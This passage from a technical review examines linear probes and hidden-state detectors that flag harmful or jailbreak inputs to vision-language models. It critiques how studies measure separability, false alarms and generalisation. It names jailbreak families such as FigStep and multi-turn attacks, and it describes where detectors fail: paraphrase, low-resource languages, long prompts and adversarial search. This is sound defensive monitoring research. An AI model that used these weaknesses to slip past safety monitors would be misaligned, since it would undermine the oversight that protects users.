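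Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 per cent against 96.6, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to read from the first layer, which lets its probe rely on memorised words. Their probe on a network with random weights, which took ELMo's basic word vectors as input, reached 96.3 per cent, nearly the accuracy of the trained layers, with a selectivity of 20.6. A study that compares safety probes across a VLM's layers on accuracy alone could likewise favour a layer whose probe relies more on memorisation.

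A control task for safety data could give each jailbreak template a random label and test the probe on new requests in the same templates. A control could also shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control for probes that predicted whether copying a hidden state into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control probe was trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so it could use only position, and all 50 real probes beat it. Shuffling safety labels within each topic would show whether a probe detects more than the topic.

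*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states cannot contain the answer to a random task. Its own method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, so the result depends less on how researchers tune the probe.

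None of this removes a confound. Shuffling all the labels breaks their link to both harm and the source dataset, so a probe that only distinguishes AdvBench from GQA easily beats the shuffled control.

A classifier given only the words, or only the image, shows how much of the task can be done without the VLM. If a word-counting classifier matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the fusion layers compute anything about safety. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes on text models with classifiers that used only the words. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of their advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

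*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trained classifiers on the output of FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model, and found that they performed worse than detectors that used the VLM's own hidden states. This does not prove, as the paper claims, that the VLM's internals are essential. FLAVA dates from 2022 and supplies only 768 numbers per input, so the gap may reflect a weaker encoder and have nothing to do with safety training. A fairer comparison would use a model of similar size and quality without safety training. Baselines that use only the image or only the text also cannot detect harm that exists only in the combination of the two, so they are expected to score low on such examples.

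**Matched controls**, also called hard negatives, are harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones in everything except the harm. A matched control for the door photograph would keep the lock, the question, the handwriting and the position of the note, but the note would read "Key snapped in lock, use side door." A probe that gives the two inputs different scores must have used the content of the note. *The Entanglement Wall* contains 450 such pairs of text prompts. The prompts in each pair share a topic and have similar wording but ask for different actions. Language models proposed the pairs, and the researchers reviewed every one by hand.

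Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones is laborious and removes only the confounds that someone thought to match, but the effect can be large. Balani and Panda cite a probe whose AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 after such matching on topic and form. Their own probe on Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 1.000 to 0.997 in English, but its best layer moved from 13 to 23. This fits their view that surface cues are available early and meaning takes more computation.

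Researchers can train a probe on several datasets and test it on one left out of training. If the new dataset contains both harmful and harmless examples, this test exposes a probe that learned the quirks of a particular dataset. It can't detect reliance on a cue that all the datasets share. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* trained on two families of attack and tested on a third, which checks whether a detector has learned the format of known jailbreaks.

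### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, and it doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, matters more to someone who has to act on the alarms.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of harmful requests (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity), and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The detector flags 95 of the harmful requests and 4,995 of the harmless ones, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are correct (its precision).

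If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. Raising its threshold until only one harmless request in 1,000 sets it off would make about 37 per cent of alarms correct, but the detector would catch only 58 per cent of harmful requests. Real detectors can perform worse than the bell-curve assumption implies. Balani and Panda cite a result for ShieldGemma-9B, a safety classifier from Google, which had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4 per cent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

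Small test sets cannot measure false-alarm rates this low. If 100 of the 200 fresh examples were harmless and the probe got them all right, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

A detector should also be compared with a sensible baseline, such as the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model each caught. The monitors caught no more than the model did. Comparing AUROC scores alone would not have shown this.

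### When "approximately separable" means something

Strictly, linear separability is a property of a finite set of points. Nobody can list every image and question that users might send, and even an excellent probe will misclassify some of them, so a claim about a VLM's inputs in general has to be approximate. A testable claim would be that a hyperplane fitted on one set of inputs misclassifies at most a stated share of new inputs from a named source, with harmful and harmless inputs counted separately. It should also include the best baseline's score on the same inputs. If a words-only classifier does equally well, the text was already separable before it reached the VLM.

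A reader can ask these questions of any probing study:

- How many training examples are there per dimension? If there are fewer than two, the training accuracy carries almost no information.
- Which label did the probe learn: a human judgement, the model's behaviour, the model's verdict or the harm in its answer?
- Did the researchers choose the layer, the token and the threshold without looking at the final test set?
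- Do the harmful and harmless examples come from the same datasets, with similar wording, length and images?
- How well does a classifier do with only the text, only the image or only the length?
- Does the probe still work on matched controls and on a dataset that played no part in training?
- How many harmful inputs does it catch at a false-alarm rate that its users could tolerate, and how many harmless examples went into measuring that rate?

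## Experiments that probe each layer

Several groups have measured how well a VLM's hidden states separate harmful from harmless inputs at each layer. For models of similar size and design, their estimates of where the separation appears range from layer 4 to layer 24. Differences in what they measured and which inputs they used can account for most of that range.

### One probe at every layer

Liang and colleagues trained their probes on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CogVLM, and kept a further 100 pairs of AdvBench requests and GQA questions for validation. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, a companion paper by the same group (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports that each probe used the hidden state of the final input token. Accuracy on the held-out pairs passed 90 per cent by the fourth layer and remained high in later layers. Text-only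 models typically reach that accuracy at about the tenth layer, so the group concludes that the images make safety information available in earlier layers.

That explanation is doubtful. The 2024 study of cross-modal information flow found that in LLaVA models, image information reaches the last token only in the middle layers, so a probe at layer 4 probably relies on the text. The texts are easy to tell apart because most AdvBench entries are commands to do something criminal, whereas GQA's are short questions such as "Is the light vehicle tall and large?" Training the same probes on the same texts without images would have tested the explanation directly, but the group's ablation experiments do not include this.

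The group then built a jailbreak detector from the probes. For each input, the probes that passed 90 per cent accuracy give a list of probabilities, one per layer. An autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to reproduce the lists from 320 harmless inputs. An input's score is the squared difference between its list S and the rebuilt list Ŝ:

error = ||Ŝ − S||²

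A jailbreak should produce an unfamiliar list, which the network rebuilds badly. Neither the probes nor the autoencoder trains on any jailbreaks.

In the main test, the researchers ran the detector on 400 harmless questions from SEED-Bench, a general VLM benchmark, and on harmful requests altered by five attacks. Three of the attacks disguise the request, for example by encoding it across image and text, and the other two optimise small changes to the image. The detector's average AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, or four of the 400 harmless questions, it caught at least 99.8 per cent of the inputs from each attack.

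Changing only the harmless examples, to 400 questions from the harder benchmark MM-Vet2, lowered the average AUROC to 0.980 for LLaVA, 0.982 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.968 for CogVLM. These values are still high, but the practical effect is larger than they suggest. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on about 200 harmless questions from a third benchmark, MOAT. On SEED-Bench, their reported accuracy at that threshold implies between 4 and 12 false alarms in 400. On MM-Vet2, the average harmless question scores above the threshold in every model (in LLaVA, the average is 0.107 and the threshold is 0.075). Given the highest scores they list, at least 5 to 8 per cent of the MM-Vet2 questions must set off the alarm. The true share is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that every false alarm has the highest score and every other question sits exactly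 at the threshold.

The detector's scores for MML, an attack that encodes the request, are also suspiciously uniform. On LLaVA, the average error was 0.480 with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.24 for JOOD, an attack that turns inputs into unfamiliar forms. If the detector were responding to the content of each request, its scores should vary more, so it may be recognising MML's format.

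The near-perfect scores are also weaker evidence for a flat boundary than they seem, because the autoencoder is not linear. When the researchers removed it and flagged an input if any single probe exceeded its threshold, the average AUROC fell to between 0.71 and 0.88. In the companion paper, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless and attacked inputs overlap considerably on individual layers, which they say rules out reliable direct separation. The probes still matter, since an autoencoder trained on the raw hidden states did worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.15 and 0.48.

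### Comparing hidden states with refusal words

A VLM's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the hidden state at any earlier layer to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used these scores to build a detector without training a classifier.

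They collected words that often appear when a model refuses, then added any similar words among the five highest-scoring entries at each layer. The final list has 20 entries. They represent it as a vector r with a 1 for each listed word and a 0 everywhere else, and compare it with the vocabulary scores h_l at layer l:

F_l = (h_l · r) / (||h_l|| ||r||)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the vocabulary were only "sorry", "sure" and "lock", with scores (2, 1, 2), and "sorry" were the only listed word. The numerator would be 2 and the vectors' lengths would be 3 and 1, so F would be about 0.67.

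The list includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal", so a high score does not show whether the model's hidden state contains readiness to refuse or recognition of danger. The score also depends on the form of the request. *Reading Scene States* (2026) applied it to the same 75 harmful tasks in seven forms, on three other VLMs. In the late layers, the scores for two kinds of image-based attack differed by 0.001 to 0.002 on average, a statistically significant difference in two of the models. These differences are small, but so are the scores, because 20 words are a tiny part of a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

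Jiang and colleagues used six harmless and six harmful prompts to choose the layers for their detector. At each layer they subtracted the harmless prompts' average score from the harmful prompts' average, and they kept the range of layers where this gap was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. The detector adds up the scores across the range as the area under a curve.

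| Model | XSTest (text only) | FigStep, harmful text | FigStep, text in an image | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

The table gives the AUROC. FigStep is an attack that writes the harmful request as text inside a picture. The highest scores are on MM-SafetyBench, where all the harmless examples came from another benchmark, MM-Vet. A detector that used only perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, scored 0.825 on the same LLaVA comparison, so the two sources differ in ways that have little to do with harm. On XSTest, whose harmful and harmless requests share much of their wording, HiddenDetect scored between 0.762 and 0.868.

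The choice of layers made a large difference. On FigStep images, a simplified version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.830 with the selected layers of LLaVA, compared with 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, about chance, with the layers outside the selected range. However, the choice was not entirely independent of the test set. Several of the 12 prompts follow the formats of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and one of the harmless prompts, "What is x in the equation?", appears to come from MM-Vet, all of which is in the test set.

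The researchers plotted harmful FigStep inputs and harmless MM-Vet questions for LLaVA to show where the two groups separate. The groups were mixed in the early layers, the harmful inputs had moved towards the refusal words by layer 10, and the gap was widest at layers 22 to 24. However, the researchers also write that the harmless questions score higher on refusal in those layers, which is inconsistent and would make the detector worse than chance there.

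### Early safety heads and later separation

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that VLMs answer harmful requests because "safety perception" happens before the model has fully understood the input. They studied MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B.

To locate safety perception, they ran 100 harmful requests that a model had refused, disabling one attention head at a time. They scored each head by the angle that the main direction of the final layer's activations rotated when the head was disabled. They repeated this with 100 harmless questions and discarded the heads that ranked high on both lists. The remaining heads were concentrated in the early layers. Disabling the top five made LLaVA-1.5 answer 59 per cent of the requests it had refused, counting any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer.

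To find where understanding develops, they plotted the last token's hidden states for three harmful and three harmless datasets using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a page while trying to keep neighbours together. In MiniGPT-v2, the groups were mixed in the early layers, formed separate clusters at about layer 15 and mixed again in the later layers. They also decoded the five top-scoring words at each layer and measured the share that were readable. This share began to rise steadily after layer 15 in MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5 and after layer 18 in Qwen-VL, so they took these as the "fused" layers, where understanding is most developed.

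The evidence for an order is weaker than the account suggests, because it compares heads that affect whether the model refuses with clusters that show whether its hidden states differ. An early head could contribute to refusals by passing on a single alarming word, which would not amount to perception. LLaVA-1.5 also refused only about 2 per cent of MM-SafetyBench requests in the main test, so the refused requests from which the group identified the heads are unusual.

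The method that follows from this account copies information from the fused layer f back to an earlier safety layer s. For each token, it replaces the hidden state h_s with its projection onto h_f:

h_s ← [(h_s · h_f) / (h_f · h_f)] × h_f

For example, if h_s = (2, 1) and h_f = (3, 4), then h_s · h_f = 10 and h_f · h_f = 25, so the new state is 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). The new state points in the same direction as the later state, and the earlier state affects only its length. In LLaVA-1.5, f is layer 15 and s is layer 13. The model must compute layer 15 before it can change layer 13, and layers 14 and 15 then process what is essentially their own output again.

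A linear probe then reads the scores the model gives each vocabulary entry just before it produces its first word. The system refuses if the probe estimates the probability of harm to be above one half. The large fall in attack success that Wang and colleagues report therefore comes from this classifier, and does not show that the model itself became more inclined to refuse. They trained the probe on 180 harmful and 150 harmless examples, and compared it with a plain probe trained the same way but without the projection.

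| Model | Probe | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Plain | 59.2 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| | With projection | 94.4 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Plain | 86.8 | 98.7 | 69.7 |
| | With projection | 89.4 | 98.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen-VL | Plain | 82.1 | 99.8 | 78.0 |
| | With projection | 90.6 | 99.9 | 94.7 |

These are the percentages of inputs classified correctly. On MM-SafetyBench the projection adds almost nothing because the plain probe is already close to perfect. It helps on VLGuard, where the harm can come from either the image or the text, and on MM-Vet, where the plain probe flagged 12 to 30 per cent of harmless questions. The plain probe's scores are also evidence against the idea that the model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless inputs in its later layers. The groups overlap in the t-SNE plots of those layers, but a linear probe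 on the model's final output still separated most of the inputs.

No particular layer stands out in the results either. Across the eight pairs of layers the researchers tried in Qwen-VL, overall accuracy ranged only from 95.7 to 98.5 per cent. Projecting from layer 7 to layer 6, long before the supposed point of understanding, gave 96.5 per cent.

Their most informative test used harmful and harmless examples with a similar structure, and only ten examples for training. On pairs that imitate the image format of MM-SafetyBench, the plain probe was between 94.6 and 98.6 per cent accurate, so format alone does not explain its success. On VLGuard, its accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 was 90.3 per cent, but its AUROC was 0.50. Both figures can be right only if most of the test examples belonged to one class, so that accuracy is not evidence that the probe detected harmful examples.

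### The studies against the checklist

| Question | Liang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples per dimension | About 0.06 in Qwen2.5-VL | No trained weights | About 0.01 in LLaVA-1.5, which has some 32,000 vocabulary entries |
| What the label records | Source dataset | Source dataset, except in XSTest | Source dataset, except in VLGuard |
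| Choices made without the test set | Yes: separate validation pairs and threshold data | Mostly: 12 prompts, with some overlap | Layers chosen by a rule, then compared with others on test data |
| Similar harmful and harmless examples | No | XSTest and part of the FigStep text test | VLGuard and the format-matched pairs |
| Baseline using only text, image or length | No | Perplexity | No |
| Test data absent from training | Yes | Yes | In some tests |
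| Evidence on false alarms | 400 harmless inputs per test set | AUROC only | 4 to 13 per cent of MM-Vet flagged |

With so few examples per dimension, only the held-out scores of the two sets of probes are informative. Those scores are high enough to rule out memorisation, but the probes may still be picking up differences between datasets, because few tests control for wording or format and most of those give lower scores. The exception is the format-matched version of MM-SafetyBench, on which a plain linear probe did well in all three models.

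None of the three labels records the model's own assessment. HiddenDetect's word list comes closest, but all three studies evaluate against labels that people or dataset builders supplied.

### Where separation appears

| Measure | Model | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy above 90 per cent (Liang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, CogVLM | From as early as 4 |
| Similarity to refusal words (Jiang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.6 | 16–29, widest gap at 22–24 |
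| The same measure, as Liang and colleagues ran it | Qwen2.5-VL | 24 |
| Readable decoded words (Wang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5; Qwen2.5-VL | 15; 18 |

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, add another middle-layer estimate. They compared 500 jailbreak inputs with 500 MM-Vet questions in LLaVA-OneVision, using three measures of how tightly each group clusters and how far apart the groups lie. All three rose sharply at layer 16, peaked at 17 and then declined. The layers whose removal most increased harmful answers were also 16 to 18 in that model, but 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL. *JailBound*, which named the "safety decision boundary" of the fusion layers, reports 100 per cent probe accuracy "across all layers". However, its appendix shows poor accuracy in layers 0 to 4.

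Much of the disagreement arises because a trained probe can find a difference that clustering misses. Suppose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, each varying with a standard deviation of 1 within both groups, and the groups' averages are 4 apart along one direction and identical in all others. The best linear probe uses only that direction and classifies 97.7 per cent of points correctly. Two random points from the same group are typically 84.7 apart, and two from different groups 84.8, so a clustering measure would show almost no separation. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and Fu and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions first, but it is still true that clusters become visible only when the difference between the groups is large compared with the other variation.

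A score based on refusal words would probably also miss an early difference between harmful and harmless inputs. Intermediate states can differ before they resemble any word, and decoded words become readable only from about layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5. A model that separated harmful from harmless inputs at layer 8 and prepared a refusal at layer 22 could produce both Liang and colleagues' result and HiddenDetect's.

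The inputs also affect where a probe can find harm. AdvBench states the harm in plain text, so a probe needs no image information to find it. In FigStep, the text asks the model to fill in a numbered list and only the picture shows what the list is about, so the last token cannot register the harm until image information reaches it. Jiang and colleagues found that refusal signals peak in later layers for jailbreaks that include generated images than for text-only ones, whereas Liang and colleagues claim the opposite, that images make safety information appear in earlier layers. The two findings are compatible if the early-layer probes rely mainly on text.

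Experiments on text-only models also show that the best layer depends on the task. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average projection of harmful prompts onto a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while that of benign prompts stayed near zero. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reads its probes at about two thirds of the model's depth, where it found malicious and benign prompts easiest to separate linearly. Balani and Panda's best layer also moved deeper after they matched their prompts. If a probe works best at an early layer, the examples may therefore differ in some simple way.

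The choice of token explains less of the disagreement, because all three main studies read the last position. That choice can still create false separation in the earliest layers. *MIRAGE* (2026) probed a text-only Qwen model on 20 malicious and 20 benign prompts. The probe separated them perfectly at the embedding layer, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is. When the prompts were given matching final tokens, that probe's AUROC fell to 0.500, while probes in the decoder layers remained nearly perfect. GQA questions end in a question mark and most AdvBench commands do not, so a safety probe could use the punctuation to separate them. Fixed tokens after the user's text would remove this difference at the embedding layer, but attention could copy the punctuation into the last token within a layer or two.

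VLMs may also represent harm in images differently from harm in text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that five linear directions could capture text safety, while visual safety needed at least 50. One hyperplane can still separate inputs that differ along 50 directions, but it needs training examples that cover them. A probe trained on AdvBench requests with matching pictures is unlikely to learn the visual directions, because the text always contains the harm.

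## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Users will send requests unlike anything in AdvBench or GQA, so a safety boundary is useful only if it also works on such out-of-distribution inputs. Most tests on these inputs used only text prompts, which allow tighter control over wording but don't show whether the boundary works on images.

### Probes that learn the form of a request

The largest drops in performance appear in *False Sense of Security*, which tested seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on text alone. The researchers trained a classifier on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, using harmless examples from Alpaca and harmful questions from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested it on held-out examples from the same datasets and on three datasets not used in training.

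| Test data | Accuracy across models and training sets (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 98.8–100 |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 79.2–95.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0–30.5 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.4–43.4 |

The losses were 4 to 21 points on Dolly but 56 to 99 on the two harmful sets. The study's summary range of 15 to 99 obscures this difference. The probes classified almost all unfamiliar inputs as harmless.

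That pattern leaves two possibilities open. HarmBench requests might score no higher than Dolly's, in which case the probe no longer separates the two. Or they might still score higher, but with both groups now on the harmless side of the threshold, and moving the threshold would then recover much of the lost accuracy. An AUROC between HarmBench and Dolly could distinguish these cases, but accuracy on HarmBench alone cannot, because it contains only harmful requests.

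The researchers suspected that the probes had learned the form of harmful requests, so they ran several controls. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84 to 100 per cent on the familiar data, mostly above 95. The datasets are therefore easy to tell apart by wording, though the probes may have used something else.

In a more direct control, GPT-4o removed the harm from the harmful requests but kept their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of the rewritten requests as harmful. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless requests to remove the original phrasing, changing only their form, and the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process".

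These results are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and alarming words. They are weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain, because the harmful training examples were worded differently from Alpaca's, so nothing in training penalized a probe for relying on phrasing.

### The same probe in other languages

Balani and Panda found that their probe performed almost as well in English on XSTest's similarly worded prompts as on their original prompts. They also tested their English-trained probes on machine translations of both sets into nine languages. Both of their models are text-only. The table gives the AUROC for six of the languages on Qwen2.5-7B.

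| Language | AdvBench against Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The boundary seems to hold after translation into any language when the harmless examples are easy, but when they are hard it fails in languages with little training text. Results for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, were almost the same, with 0.547 for Amharic.

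Bad translation could also explain the drop in AUROC. To test this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how many character sequences they shared with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but their AUROC fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively. However, this check can miss translation errors. XSTest's harmless prompts often depend on a double meaning, and a translator that renders "kill" literally in the Python question may produce a strange or violent sentence. Translating it back restores "kill", so the score would still be high.

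Telugu also needs about eight tokens for each English word, compared with one for Mandarin, and this difference accounts for roughly half of the pattern. Yet Hindi needs more than five and lost little performance, and nine languages are too few to settle the cause. The paper also describes XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as safe requests written to look unsafe, which would make the labels meaningless. XSTest does contain 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, matching the experiment, so the description is probably a mistake.

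### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A single pair of training and test sets may be unusually easy or hard. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) therefore uses 18 datasets, leaving out each in turn to test a probe trained on the other 17. Across four models, all tested on text alone, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100) than this stricter test. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing directions that identify the dataset, did not close the gap.

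*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the protocol with 29 datasets on Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviation of accuracy across left-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 in cross-validation, and the choice of left-out dataset affected accuracy more than the design of the probe did. Twenty-two of the 29 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless inputs, so much of that variation must come from the probe's threshold.

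A probe that ranks inputs well can still have a badly placed threshold. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a threshold meant to block 1 per cent of a collection of everyday instructions blocked 26 per cent of a benchmark's harmless prompts.

*Prompted to Discriminate* tries to improve the ranking by changing what the model is doing when the probe reads it. After the user's message, the monitor adds a short instruction asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input. The probe reads the last token of that instruction, and the monitor then discards the added text so that the user's answer stays the same. The researchers compared several instructions on three models, using 13 text-prompt benchmarks and leaving out one at a time. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points out of 100, averaged over the nine benchmarks that contain malicious inputs.

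| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a classification helped, but naming the real classes hardly affected the ranking and improved results only at strict thresholds. The largest gains came where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, for example, Llama's AUROC rose from 81 to 91. Qwen started close to the maximum, so it had little room to improve.

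The A/B result makes it unlikely that the probe is just reading out a verdict the model is about to give, since the letters have no meaning. On Gemma, malicious inputs from different datasets had pointed in scattered directions, and the instruction brought them closer to a shared one. The researchers do not claim that the probe detects real harmfulness. Their instruction is itself a pattern in the input, and a gain of up to four points is small compared with the gap Fomin measured, although the two studies used different benchmarks.

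### What a deployed monitor has to handle

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind faced these problems in a working product. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because an attacker's request can closely resemble a defender's, and both resemble ordinary programming. Gemini also accepts images, but the study treats it as a language model.

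The team required the monitor to handle nine kinds of input. It should not flag ordinary short prompts, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, harmless multi-turn conversations, or very long prompts from ordinary users. It should catch attacks in short prompts, conversations and long prompts, as well as known jailbreaks and attacks found by automated search. Training covered only five of the nine. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and the team chose thresholds using data of a different kind from the test data.

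Long prompts caused the most trouble because the other tokens can dilute the signal from a harmful instruction. Suppose a probe scores every token and averages the scores, giving 4 to each of the 50 tokens in a harmful instruction and −1 to every other token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, which counts as harmful. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens with the same instruction, the average is −0.975, which counts as harmless.

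Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum, which stays at 4 regardless of prompt length. But a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a token with an unusually high score, so another of their designs averages the scores in each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. Training on long prompts instead raised the training cost more than tenfold. Better designs solved the length problem, but broad generalisation also required varied training data.

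Their final system uses two thresholds. The monitor accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash consulted on about 8 per cent of prompts, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide. This design makes sense if probes are unreliable mainly on borderline inputs, but it would not help with the HarmBench requests above if the probe scores them below the lower threshold. Deliberate evasion is also a problem, because an attacker who can repeatedly test inputs against a detector can usually find some that it misses.

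### Measuring distance to known examples in VLMs

VLM detectors are often trained without attack examples. Liang and colleagues' autoencoder, for instance, learns what harmless inputs look like and flags anything unfamiliar, which can include harmless inputs.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows this with JailDAM, another detector trained only on harmless inputs. In its original test, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913, and 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the test also included harmless datasets from new fields, including questions about medical scans, the AUROC fell to 0.706 and 57 per cent of alarms were correct.

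Their own method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), compares an input with known harmful examples as well as harmless ones. To choose layers, they used pairs of prompts with nearly identical wording, such as one about sniping the best deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. The harmful and harmless prompts lay furthest apart, relative to their spread, in layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A small neural network then compresses the last token's hidden state to 256 numbers. It is trained to keep examples from the same dataset together, different datasets apart, and the harmful and harmless averages far from each other.

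One version of the score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point z lies from the centre μ of a cluster in units of the cluster's own spread:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the cluster varies in each direction. Suppose the harmless cluster is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the harmful cluster is centred at (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. A new input at (4, 0) is 2 units from the harmful centre and 4 from the harmless one, but it is 2 standard deviations from the harmful centre and only 1 from the harmless one.

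The method fits one cluster to each training dataset. An input's contrastive score is its distance to the nearest harmless cluster minus its distance to the nearest harmful cluster, and higher scores suggest harm. A medical scan might lie 9 units from the nearest harmless cluster and 14 from the nearest harmful one. A detector that flags everything more than 5 units from known harmless data would flag the scan, but this method would not, because the scan's score is 9 − 14 = −5.

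The other version doesn't use clusters. It scales every vector to the same length, measures the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest harmful example, and subtracts the second from the first.

The researchers mixed text and image inputs from many sources and held back one family of attacks from JailbreakV-28K, a large collection of jailbreaks, for the test. The table gives the RCS detectors' averages over 20 training runs and includes HiddenDetect, the detector based on refusal words, for comparison.

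| Model | Detector | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught (per cent) | Harmless inputs flagged (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, layer 16 | Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2 | 15.2 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 0.977 | 94.1 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, layers 16–29 | HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 98.2 | 24.2 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 0.961 | 96.3 | 18.7 |
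| Qwen2.5-VL, layers 22–26 | HiddenDetect | 0.799 | 85.4 | 37.3 |

This is the best evidence so far that a VLM's hidden states can be used to detect a kind of attack absent from training, but false alarms are a serious problem. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 100 of the Mahalanobis detector's alarms on LLaVA would be correct. The false-alarm rate also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about five points for that detector. The researchers attribute this to the compressing network, which has about a million weights and only 2,000 training examples. They argue that an operator could use validation data to set a stricter threshold.

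The results provide little evidence about a linear boundary, because neither the compressing network nor the cluster-based rule is linear. Both versions failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns when training contained no such examples. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved performance.

### Thresholds that do not travel

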